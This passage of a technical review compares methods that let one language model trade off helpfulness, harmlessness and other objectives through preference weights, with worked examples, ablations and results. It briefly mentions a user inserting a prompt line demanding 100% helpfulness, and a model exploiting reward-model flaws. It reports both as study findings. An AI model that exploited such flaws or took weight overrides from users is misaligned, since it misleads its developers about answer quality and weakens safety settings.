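*W*(*w*) = *W*₀ + Σₖ σₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ + *s*(*w*₁*a*₁*b*₁ᵀ + *w*₂*a*₂*b*₂ᵀ)

where *W*₀ is the frozen matrix, the sum runs over the eight shared pieces, and *s* is a learned scale. Moving the preference vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) removes one rank-one piece and brings in another, while the other eight stay the same. This takes few parameters, but each objective gets only one direction per matrix to express everything that sets it apart.

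### Conditional Language Policy

Wang and colleagues describe Panacea as a special case of their more general framework, Conditional Language Policy (CLP). Developers choose which part of the network to copy for each objective, and all preference vectors share the rest. Before generating an answer, the model averages the copies, using the entries of the preference vector as weights. With two objectives, if a parameter is 0.30 in the first copy and −0.10 in the second, the model uses 0.22 at (0.8, 0.2) and −0.02 at (0.2, 0.8).

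The model also generates its training answers with averaged parameters, and each copy receives the gradient multiplied by its own weight. With weights (0.8, 0.2), the first copy gets four times the gradient of the second, and with (1, 0) the second gets none. Unlike separately trained specialists, the copies learn together from mixed rewards whenever both weights are nonzero.

CLP comes in three variants:

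- The full variant copies every parameter, so two objectives need twice the storage of one model and five need five times.
- The attention variant copies only attention layers, which let the model relate each token to the others. In the largest model that Wang and colleagues tested on news summaries, the copied layers held about 20% of the parameters, so two objectives need about 1.2 times the storage of one model and five need 1.8 times.
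- The logit variant copies only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text so far into a score for each possible next token.

In the logit variant, the internal representation of a given text is the same for every preference vector, so the next-token scores can only change linearly with the preference weights. The ideal next-token probabilities generally don't follow this linear rule, so the logit variant usually can't match the ideal policy.

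Wang and colleagues tested all three on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They used T5 models, mostly with 220 million parameters, and trained them for 30,000 steps with REINFORCE, which is related to PPO but simpler. One reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, another measured whether the article supported the summary, and a third measured overall quality. The support reward tends to favour short summaries, and the other two favour detail.

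For an article about Super Bowl viewing figures, the full variant with most of the weight on support wrote "The Super Bowl has attracted a huge audience". With most of the weight on overlap, it wrote a longer sentence that included the number of viewers, 120.8 million. For an article about a radio presenter, the logit variant produced the same summary at all three weightings, and the prompted model changed only a few words.

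The same pattern held across the dataset. The full and attention variants gave well-spread outcomes, while outcomes from the logit variant and the prompted model mostly bunched together. With three rewards, the attention variant did about as well as the full one while using a fifth as much extra memory. The logit variant's outcomes also collapsed to a small region in a later test with a three-billion-parameter model.

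Prompting improved with both training and model size. The full and attention variants responded to the preference weights after 10,000 steps, but the prompted model needed 60,000. Even after 90,000 steps, its range was narrower than the full variant's. The prompted outcomes for support and quality collapsed to a single point with a 60-million-parameter model but spread out much better with 770 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the preference weights to the full variant's prompt, which helped slightly with one pair of rewards and made little difference with another.

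To check that these results didn't depend only on the reward models, the researchers also used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare summaries of 2,000 articles. Its judgements favoured the full variant over prompting by 11.6% and the attention variant over prompting by 16.5%, so the full variant's extra parameters don't seem to have helped much.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference between the variants in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Their models take a risk level instead of a preference vector. At a risk level of 0.1, for example, training aims to improve the average score of the worst 10% of answers. A small network turns the risk level into mixing weights for five sets of parameters. The researchers compared prompt, logit and attention conditioning in the same training set-up. Both parameter-based versions beat the prompt, but the attention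 version was only slightly better than the logit version. The comparison used a 70-million-parameter model, close to the size at which Wang and colleagues saw prompting collapse, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras's method, LambdaMix, applies the same idea to low-rank adapters and trains them with GRPO. They write the preference vector as λ. Each adapted matrix is

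*W*(λ) = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) Σₜ λₜ*B*ₜ*A*ₜ

where *W*₀ is the frozen matrix and *B*ₜ*A*ₜ is the adapter for objective *t*. The rank *r* is 8 and the scaling constant α is 128, so the adapters' contribution is multiplied by 16. Suppose that, after scaling, the helpfulness adapter adds 0.20 to an entry of 0.50 and the harmlessness adapter subtracts 0.10. The entry is then 0.64 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.46 at (0.2, 0.8). Every *B*ₜ starts at zero, so before training the model behaves like the original at every preference vector.

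The same λ weights the rewards. In each update, the model mixes its adapters according to λ and generates eight answers to each of eight prompts. The trainer standardises each objective's rewards within each group of eight answers by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then sums the standardised rewards, weighted by λ, standardises those sums over the whole batch, and makes a GRPO update with a KL penalty.

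Training cycles through four preference vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. All four start at equal weights and then shift toward these values. By Karouzos and Aletras's formula, the vectors headed for (1, 0) and (0, 1) put more than 99% of the weight on one objective after about 40 of the 500 updates. So nearly half of the updates train one adapter almost entirely on one reward, like a specialist. The adapters learn to work in combination mostly from the updates at equal weights and near the random draw.

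Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many prompts that invite harmful answers. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.8735, compared with 0.7760 for a prompted model. Its helpfulness span was 1.931, compared with 0.300 for the prompted model. The table gives the results for all four models and lists the helpfulness span before the harmlessness span.

| Model | LambdaMix hypervolume | Prompt hypervolume | Panacea hypervolume | LambdaMix spans | Prompt spans |
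|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.373 | 3.74, 4.94 | 0.43, 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.633 | 0.79, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.691 | 1.93, 1.98 | 0.30, 0.38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.707 | 1.11, 1.68 | 0.42, 1.21 |

LambdaMix was also more predictable than the prompted model on Qwen3.5-9B, with one reversal across both objectives compared with five. On the smallest model, LambdaMix had three reversals, all in harmlessness.

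Olmo 3 7B is an exception to LambdaMix's lead. On that model, a hierarchical mixture of experts, which routes between separately trained adapters and a merged version of them, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix. It reached 0.784 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.558 on maths problems with formatting instructions, compared with 0.763 and 0.529 for LambdaMix. LambdaMix still beat every other conditioned model on Olmo.

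All of these tasks have two objectives, and Karouzos and Aletras leave tasks with more objectives for future work. Wang and colleagues' results with three rewards give some reason to expect that mixing parameters can work with more than two, but their models were much smaller and they used a different algorithm.

### What the ablations show

Karouzos and Aletras also trained versions of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B with the adapter mixture, the reward weights, or both fixed at (0.5, 0.5), and tested each version at the same eleven mixtures.

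| Varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights leaves every span below 0.2. If only the mixture varies, every mixture trains towards the same equally weighted reward. If only the reward weights vary, the model has no input that indicates which weights apply, so it learns the average. In that case, both adapters also get the same multiplier in every update, so nothing pushes them to specialise.

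More surprisingly, the version that varied neither scored a hypervolume of 0.820, well above the prompted model's 0.776, even though it trained only on equal weights. Almost half of LambdaMix's hypervolume lead over prompting therefore appeared even when the preference vector played no part in training.

A comparison with a specialist model suggests the same. Karouzos and Aletras trained an ordinary single-adapter model for equal weights, with the same reward normalisation. It scored 5.04 for helpfulness and 7.75 for harmlessness, for a hypervolume of about 0.73. Two adapters trained for the same equal weights reached 0.82. The difference might come from the extra capacity, the adapters' starting values or the effective size of each update. The ablation is good evidence that varying both parts together makes the model steerable, but the hypervolume lead is much weaker evidence that adapters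 are a better interface than prompts.

Reward normalisation had mixed effects. Standardising each objective raised hypervolume for all four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, including from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. On the maths task it helped two models and hurt two, with the largest loss on Qwen3-4B, from 0.737 to 0.656. It also hurt both models tested on a third task, which was to rewrite online comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered LambdaMix's score on this task from 0.438 to 0.386, below Panacea's 0.395.

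Standardising cancels differences in units, which helps when reward models use unrelated scales, but it can change how much each objective matters. Suppose four of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and all eight follow both formatting instructions except one correct answer, which follows only one. With equal weights and raw scores, that answer gets 0.75 and a wrong answer with perfect formatting gets 0.50. After standardising, the correct answer gets −0.77 and the wrong one −0.29. Formatting varies so little within the group that missing one instruction now lowers the total more than getting the problem wrong. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that this kind of effect explains the losses on the maths task.

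### Is a prompt enough?

Lee and colleagues are more favourable to prompts, concluding that a single prompted model can cover the trade-offs without extra architecture. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts training towards the preference vectors that the model currently serves worst. On the BeaverTails dataset, its hypervolume was 10.59 against Panacea's 7.72 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 8.87 against 4.46 for humour and helpfulness. On summarisation, MAESTRO again had the higher hypervolume, but Panacea had the higher mean weighted return, 0.670 against 0.604.

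The results of Lee and colleagues and those of Karouzos and Aletras are both compatible with ranking LambdaMix first, prompting second and Panacea third. Lee and colleagues didn't test a jointly trained adapter mixture such as LambdaMix or CLP. Karouzos and Aletras also found that prompting usually beats Panacea, with a higher hypervolume in seven of their ten combinations of task and model.

Neither study is a strong test of Panacea, though, because both teams built their own versions. Lee and colleagues had no code they could run in their set-up, so they reimplemented the method and tried three learning rates. In Karouzos and Aletras's experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.691, barely above the untrained model's 0.685, so their version may have needed different settings.

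The real disagreement is about how well prompting steers. Lee and colleagues' model moved from a full answer to a refusal on the question about hunting, whereas Karouzos and Aletras's prompted models often changed very little. Many other things differed between the experiments:

| | CLP | MAESTRO | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | T5, 60M to 3B | Llama 2, 7B | Olmo 3 and Qwen, 4B to 27B |
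| Algorithm | REINFORCE | PPO | GRPO |
| What the prompted model trains | All parameters | Rank-64 adapter | Rank-8 adapter |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Preference sampling in the main method | Mostly uniform, one vector per batch | Adaptive, one vector per prompt | Four vectors moving out from the centre, one per update |
| Preference text | Each weight repeated five times | Percentages and descriptions | Short labels and weights |
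| Better interface | Parameter mixing | Prompt, against Panacea | Adapter mixing |

Several of these differences put prompting at a disadvantage in the LambdaMix study. Its prompts named the objectives with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and "ifeval_constraint" but didn't explain them, although Lee and colleagues found that explanations help. Every prompt in the rewriting task also asked for a "balanced operating point", whatever the weights were. The prompted model had one rank-8 adapter, while LambdaMix had two.

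The prompted model may also have needed more training. LambdaMix and MAESTRO used similar amounts of data (32,000 answers and, on BeaverTails, about 30,000 prompts). But Lee and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and made four passes over each batch of answers, while Karouzos and Aletras used each answer once. Wang and colleagues' prompted model needed six times as many steps as CLP to become steerable, so a short training run probably favours parameter mixing.

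Some of MAESTRO's lead over Panacea could come from its adaptive sampling, since Panacea trained on a fixed distribution. Putting the weights in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 with MO-ODPO, which also puts the weights in the prompt, the model's outcomes stayed close together as the weights changed. They suspect that the result depends mostly on how steerable the model was before training.

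Larger models may narrow the gap between prompting and LambdaMix, at least on some tasks. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LambdaMix's harmlessness span was 5.2 times that of prompting with the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 1.4 times with the 27-billion-parameter one. There was no such improvement on the maths task, where accuracy with the 27-billion-parameter model varied by 0.483 under LambdaMix and 0.073 under prompting.

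A fair test would use the same starting model, algorithm, reward normalisation and sequence of preference vectors for every interface. Each interface would have the same number of trainable parameters, so a prompted model with one rank-16 adapter would be compared with a mixture of two rank-8 adapters. Researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each interface and train each until it stopped improving. The prompt would explain the objectives in plain language. Several random seeds would also help, since Lee and colleagues report averages over five runs but Karouzos and Aletras give single figures in their tables.

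For now, the evidence favours parameter mixing when training is short or the model is small. It doesn't show whether a large model with a well-written prompt and enough training would perform as well.

### Storage and mixed requests

Storage is rarely a reason to avoid adapters. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompted model's single adapter has 6.6 million parameters and LambdaMix's two have 13.2 million. Adapters for ten objectives would have about 66 million, still less than 1% of the base model. Full CLP would need ten copies of the whole network.

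The methods also take a similar amount of time to train. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, prompt and attention conditioning each took about 8% longer to train than a model with one fixed risk level, and logit conditioning took about 15% longer. Logit conditioning also needed about 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 or 15 for the others.

The interfaces differ more when a server handles many users at once. A prompted model uses the same parameters for everyone, so it can process requests with different preference vectors together, though the prompts are longer. The position of the preference weights in the prompt also matters, because servers often save their computation for text that many requests share. If the weights come first, as in MAESTRO, the server can't reuse its computation for anything after them when they change. Karouzos and Aletras avoid this by putting the weights at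 the end.

With parameter mixing, the server can combine the parameters once and then run the result like an ordinary model. Wang and colleagues note that this takes only one averaging step per preference vector, and Karouzos and Aletras note that LambdaMix's adapters can be merged into the base model in the same way. But a merged model serves only one preference vector, so Wang and colleagues used a single vector for each training batch and conditioned the model only once per batch.

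LambdaMix has a way around this because its adapters are small. The server can leave them unmerged, apply the frozen matrix to all requests together and then add each user's own mixture:

*W*(λ)*x* = *W*₀*x* + (α/*r*) Σₜ λₜ*B*ₜ(*A*ₜ*x*)

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two rank-8 adapters add about 0.8% to the number of multiplications. With full CLP, the same approach would apply every copy of every matrix, which doubles the number of multiplications for two objectives.

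Adapters also give the operator firmer control over the preference vector. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. With LambdaMix, the operator can set λ outside the conversation, where users' messages can't change it. When the weights are written in the prompt, a user could add a line asking for 100% helpfulness.

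## What the model learns from: labelled examples, comparisons or rewards

The interface feeds the preference vector into the model, but training must still teach the model which answers fit which weights. The model can imitate existing answers labelled with their scores, learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, or maximise a weighted reward, as in the GRPO step described earlier. The choice affects how far the model can improve on its training data and what the numbers in a user's request mean.

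### Imitating scored answers

SteerLM, which Dong and others introduced in 2023, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce existing answers. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to Llama 2. Developers train an attribute prediction model on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and humour, then use it to label a larger set of answers. The language model learns to produce each answer from its prompt and labels, which run from 0 to 4. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a similar baseline that lists the labels in the prompt, which might begin "Attributes: helpfulness:4, humor:1".

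Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, do the labelling with reward models. Their method, RiC, scores every answer in a dataset on each objective, standardises the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, rounds them to one decimal place and adds them to the prompt. The loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

−log π_θ(*y* | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ)

where *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the scores that *y* actually received. Take answer B from the four-answer example, with its scores left unstandardised. The prompt then includes the scores 0.7 and 0.7, and the model trains to produce B. If it gives B a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39, and raising the probability to 50% lowers the loss to 0.69. Answer D is also a training example, with the scores 0.4 and 0.8 in its prompt. Nothing in the loss makes B better than D. The model only learns which answers go with which scores,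 and the user supplies the ambition later by requesting high ones.

This is simple and takes fairly little compute. Yang, Pan and colleagues report using about 10% of the GPU hours that separate RLHF runs take. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it took closer to 20%, or 20.12 GPU hours, more than twice as many as MAESTRO.

However, imitation doesn't check whether the model's answers earn the scores requested in its prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) raises this problem with the original SteerLM and addresses it in SteerLM 2.0, which samples several answers from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards the ideal conditional distribution. By Bayes' rule, that distribution weights an answer's ordinary probability by the chance that it would earn the requested ratings. The original method mostly trains on answers from existing datasets, with an optional final round of sampling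 from the model, according to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024).

Existing datasets also contain few answers that score well on several objectives at once. RiC therefore adds rounds in which the model generates its own training data. For each prompt, the developers request the maximum score on every objective except one, and a random score on that one. They then discard any answer that falls below a threshold on all objectives, such as the 70th percentile of scores.

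This filter can remove good compromises. For the four example answers, the 70% thresholds would be about 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.82 for harmlessness. A and C pass because each exceeds one threshold, while B and D fall below both. With thousands of answers, some balanced ones will probably pass, but the filter still favours answers that score very high on one measure.

### Turning weights into target scores

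A user of RiC who has a preference vector needs to convert it into target scores. The simplest conversion gives each objective a target at the matching point of its range:

target = minimum + *w*ₖ × (maximum − minimum)

Yang, Pan and colleagues found that this usually falls short of the Pareto front, so they derived other conversions from assumptions about which combinations of scores are possible. For one, they assume that the attainable scores fill a quarter circle, and divide each weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights before applying the formula above. Their experiments use another, which sets the target to the maximum for every objective whose weight is at least 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of objectives. For smaller weights, the target falls in proportion to the weight.

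In the four-answer example, both scores range from 0.1 to 1.0. The conversions give these targets, with helpfulness first:

| Conversion | Equal weights | Weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.82, 0.28) |
| Quarter circle | (0.74, 0.74) | (0.97, 0.32) |
| Maximum above 1/*M* | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.46) |

The proportional targets at equal weights are worse than B on both objectives, so a model that matched them exactly would have to avoid its best compromise. The other two conversions produce target combinations that none of the four answers achieves. The model then has to extrapolate from its training examples, and the loss does not guarantee how it will behave. Extrapolation seems to work reasonably well in practice, since higher targets generally led to higher scores and the choice of conversion made little difference.

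All three conversions need the minimum and maximum of each reward. These values depend on the dataset, so under the last conversion, a single outlier answer with a harmlessness score of 2.0 would raise the target at equal weights from 1.0 to 2.0.

A weight determines how much harmlessness the model should give up for a given gain in helpfulness, while a target score sets a level for the model to reach. On a question about soup, where the best answer is both helpful and harmless, equal weights lead to that answer, but a harmlessness target of 0.5 would favour one that is less safe than it needs to be.

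Targets have one clear advantage, though, because a request for (0.4, 0.8) describes D exactly, while no set of linear weights can select D. Pareto Conditioned Networks uses target returns in a similar way for control.

Controllable preference optimisation (CPO), which Guo and others proposed in 2024, puts the desired level of each objective in the prompt and uses a DPO-style loss to favour answers that meet those levels. It needs a score or label for every objective on every training answer. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues argue in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025) that this is often impractical because helpfulness and harmlessness data usually come from separate datasets.

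### Choosing the better of two answers

Gupta and colleagues, a team at Google, avoid the problem by creating comparisons during training. At each step of their method, MO-ODPO, they draw a preference vector, write it at the start of the prompt and have the model generate two answers. Reward models score both answers. The answer with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner *y*₊, the other becomes the loser *y*₋, and the model trains on the DPO loss:

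−log σ( β log[π_θ(*y*₊) / π_ref(*y*₊)] − β log[π_θ(*y*₋) / π_ref(*y*₋)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and all the probabilities depend on the prompt and its weights.

Suppose the preference vector is (0.8, 0.2) and the model generates answers A and C. Their weighted sums are 0.82 and 0.28, so A is labelled as preferred. Before training, the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of C lowers the loss to 0.626. With the preference vector (0.2, 0.8), the same two answers get the opposite labels, so the model learns to respond to the weights.

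Lee and colleagues point out that the size of the gap between the two answers' scores doesn't affect the loss. At (0.2, 0.8), D beats B by only 0.72 to 0.70, but this counts as much as C beating A by 0.82 to 0.28. Under a standard model of human preferences, a gap of 0.02 means people would choose D about 50.5% of the time, but MO-ODPO always labels D the winner.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO by training two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic-HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts to summarise. For TL;DR, one reward favoured comprehensive summaries and the other favoured short, factually supported ones. Over eleven weightings of the rewards, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of RiC, of blended RL models that each specialised in one reward, and of a model trained by RL with the preference weights in its prompt.

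The exception was a blend of specialists trained with online DPO. It reached the highest score on each objective and covered a very wide range, but its trade-offs between the extremes were worse. MO-ODPO also took time to become steerable. After one epoch on TL;DR, it already had higher rewards than RiC but little spread, and further training widened the spread. RiC spread out early and then stopped improving, as one would expect from imitation.

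The reward models used in training also score these fronts, so a model could do well by exploiting their flaws. Gupta and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses from each method at the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A method won on a prompt only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and if Gemini gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the baselines.

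The smallest lead was over the RL model with weights in its prompt. This result is the most informative one here because the two methods share an interface and differ mainly in the learning signal. It suggests that learning from comparisons instead of rewards modestly improves answer quality, although the fronts also show better steering.

In one published example, both models were asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with a helpfulness weight of 0.8. MO-ODPO warned against it and listed the risks, while the RL model gave instructions for a fake CV. Most people would consider MO-ODPO's answer better, but it isn't obvious that it follows the weights more closely.

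### A failed reproduction

Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce this spread on Llama 2 7B. As with Panacea, they wrote their own version, keeping the original loss, prompt template and way of building pairs. They tried three learning rates, three settings for sampling preferences and two values of β. They rescaled the rewards to roughly 0 to 1, as the Google team had. Training for four epochs raised the scores slightly but didn't spread them.

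Their explanation starts from how MO-ODPO labels its pairs. If one answer is better on both objectives, it wins at every preference vector, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. For example, an answer that scores (0.70, 0.70) always beats one that scores (0.65, 0.65). A model that mostly produces answers in a single style would generate many such pairs. The Google team trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter.

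The size of the model is probably not the main reason, since the method also gave a good front with the smaller PaLM 2. The starting model's lack of variety is a more plausible cause, but some evidence counts against it too. When Lee and colleagues scored answers from their starting model on BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards ranked two answers the same way only 26% of the time. If that also holds for two answers to the same prompt, the winner should depend on the weights in about three-quarters of pairs.

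MAESTRO's outcomes did spread out when it started from the same model, so a model that is barely steerable at first can still become steerable through training on rewards. It remains unclear whether MO-ODPO needs full fine-tuning, more training or a different starting point.

### Learning from comparisons that already exist

Generating and scoring new answers throughout training takes a lot of computation. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed set of comparisons with a separate label for each objective. It draws a preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution, computes the DPO loss for each objective and sums the losses, weighted by that vector.

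Suppose annotators preferred A to C for helpfulness and C to A for harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of *w*, the loss for this pair is

−*w* log σ(*m*) − (1 − *w*) log σ(−*m*)

where *m* is β times the change in the log-odds of A against C since the start of training. This loss is lowest when σ(*m*) = *w*. At equal weights, then, the pair leaves the odds where they started. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the best value of *m* is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the odds of A against C would have to rise about a millionfold. Under MO-ODPO's rule A would win every time at this weight, so no finite value of *m* would be enough.

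Maximising the weighted reward with the same β would instead multiply the odds by about 220, because the scores of A and C differ by 0.54. Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is, so COS-DPO would favour A just as strongly if it were only slightly more helpful than C. But without scores, no objective can gain influence by having larger ones.

Ren and colleagues give the model the preference weights through a method they call Hyper Prompt Tuning. Small networks convert the preference vector into two matrices, whose product is a mask that rescales a block of eight trainable vectors. The model processes these vectors before the prompt, as if they were extra tokens. Unlike percentages written as text, this input changes continuously with the weights.

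The experiments tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF with GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. On Alpaca, one conditioned model reached a hypervolume of 0.1689 after 8,520 seconds of training. Separate models for each weighting reached 0.1687 after 94,156 seconds, and a blend of two specialists reached 0.1427 after 17,139 seconds. On GPT-2, the conditioned model reached 0.194, compared with 0.177 for the separate models and 0.184 for the blend.

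The savings are impressive, but these hypervolumes measure how well each model's probabilities fit the comparison labels, not the quality of the answers it generates. A model can rank two existing answers correctly even if it is unlikely to write either. The language-model results therefore give no direct evidence that users would notice a difference when they change the weights.

Ren and colleagues also prove that operators can adjust β after training. Averaging the trained model's scores equally with the starting model's gives an optimal solution for twice the original β. They checked this on a model that ranks web-search results.

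### Matching rewards to weights

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so it can account for how much better one answer is than another. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, keeps the usual weighted reward and adds a penalty when the reward vector deviates from the preference vector.

In a small control task that serves as a motivating example, a fisherman has 200 time steps and can spend each one fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success either way. However he divides his time, he collects 100 items on average, so the Pareto front is a straight line from 100 pieces of wood to 100 fish.

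With a weight of 0.6 on wood, a 60–40 split between wood and fish scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, while gathering only wood scores 0.6 × 100 = 60. The weighted sum therefore favours wood alone at every weight above one-half and fish alone at every weight below it. *One Model for All* found that controllers trained on weighted sums were mostly dominated by one objective, while a single MOC controller produced mixtures close to the requested proportions.

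The first result, gathering only wood, is correct if 0.6 and 0.4 are exchange rates. MOC treats the same numbers as proportions of the outcome, which makes them closer to RiC's target scores. A user who wants some of everything will prefer MOC's interpretation.

Proportions also depend on the units used. Suppose each fish counts as two portions. The fisherman would then have to spend 75% of the time on wood, instead of 60%, to get wood and portions in a ratio of 60 to 40, even though the task and the stated preference are the same.

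### The two-part objective

For language models, MOC maximises

*c*₁ × *w*·*J* − *c*₂ × max(0, MSE(average *R*, *w*) − φ)

Here *J* is the list of ordinary RLHF objectives, *R* is the reward vector, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. The tolerance φ is 0.1, so small mismatches incur no penalty. The coefficients *c*₁ and *c*₂ are non-negative and sum to one.

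A min-norm rule sets these coefficients at each step. Each part of the objective has a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters improves that part fastest. The rule finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 1), it uses *c*₁ = 0.1 and *c*₂ = 0.9, and the combined step is (0.3, 0.9). This step improves both parts at the same rate, so the part with the larger gradient doesn't dominate. If no direction improves both, the rule gives a step of zero.

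MOC applies the rule to advantages rather than gradients, because computing separate gradients for billions of parameters would be slow. An advantage measures how much better an answer did than expected on one objective. The method needs about as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and *One Model for All* reports training a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

Before comparing rewards with weights, MOC converts each reward to

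(reward − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1

An average answer therefore scores about 1 on every objective, whereas the weights sum to 1 across all objectives. To match the preference vector (0.8, 0.2), an answer has to be 0.4 standard deviations below average on helpfulness and 1.6 below average on harmlessness. To match equal weights, it has to be one standard deviation below average on both. So the penalty by itself favours worse answers.

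An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this interpretation. Kendall's tau in the table measures how closely the order of the outcomes matches the order of the weights. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

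The penalty is meant to give control, but it gave almost none on its own. Adding it to the weighted reward improved both measures considerably. The advantages suggest why. Suppose the preference vector is (0.8, 0.2), both average rewards are 1, and an answer is one unit more helpful than expected and one unit less harmless. The weighted reward and the penalty then both push its probability up by 0.6. If an answer is instead one unit better than expected on both objectives, the weighted reward pushes its probability up by 1 and the penalty pushes it down by 1. The min-norm rule then gives each a coefficient of one-half, so they cancel.

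MOC would therefore reinforce answers that trade one objective for the other and fail to reinforce some that improve both. PPO usually estimates advantages token by token, so the cancellation won't be exact, but the effect would help explain how a penalty with such odd targets can make a model more steerable.

On Llama 2, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3 for RiC and 9.0 for specialists. For humour and helpfulness, MOC had 14.2, RiC 6.7 and the specialists 6.8. MOC's lead for humour and helpfulness is surprisingly large, since good specialists should be hard to beat by a factor of two. The comparison used only five specialists but eleven settings for MOC, which accounts for some of the gap, and the specialists may have needed more training. *One Model for All* also tests MOC on preference vectors that weren't used in its training.

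### When one reward drowns out another

Changing the units of a reward changes what the weights mean, as in the earlier four-answer example. Real reward models often have unrelated units. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, for example, the helpfulness score comes from a model of human preferences and the humour score is the raw output of a classifier.

A reward's influence on the total depends on how much it varies, so adding 100 to every harmlessness score would change no comparison. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3 and harmlessness one of 3, and the user weights them 80% and 20%, they contribute 0.24 and 0.6 to the variation in the total. The effective split is then about 29% to 71%, so harmlessness has more influence even though the user gave helpfulness more weight.

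The table shows what happens to the four example answers when harmlessness is scored from 0 to 10. "Rescaled" scores are the original scores with harmlessness divided by ten. "Ranked" scores are equally spaced, from 0 for the worst of the four answers on an objective to 1 for the best.

| Weights and scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), raw | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| (0.8, 0.2), rescaled | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
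| (0.8, 0.2), ranked | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Equal, raw | 1.00 | 3.85 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Equal, rescaled | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Equal, ranked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With raw scores, C, the refusal, ranks first for a user who puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness. An MO-ODPO trainer would label C the winner against every other answer, and the model would learn to refuse. Both fixes restore A as the best answer.

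Rescaling requires the developers to know each reward's range and is sensitive to outliers. If one answer in the dataset scored 40 for harmlessness, dividing by 40 would put all the others in the bottom quarter of the scale and cut the objective's influence to a quarter of what it should be. Ranking needs no range and limits the effect of outliers, but it discards the distances between answers. With equal weights, ranking can't distinguish B from the rest, because B's good harmlessness score of 7 counts only as third best of four.

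Lee and colleagues use a compromise when MAESTRO chooses which preference vectors to train on. For each objective, they compare an answer with every other answer in the batch, apply σ to each difference in reward and average the results. Large differences count as clear wins and small ones as near-ties. For the four answers in the table, this method shrinks the tenfold difference in range to about threefold. Replacing the method with ordinary rescaling barely changed their results, so its main benefit is that developers don't need to know the ranges in advance.

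In MAESTRO, the language model still trains on the raw weighted rewards, so the meaning of "80% helpful" depends on the reward models. RiC and LambdaMix standardise the scores, so the meaning depends instead on how much the scores vary in a particular dataset or group of answers. An operator who replaces a reward model and retrains may therefore need new weights to get the same behaviour.

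## Which preferences to sample during training

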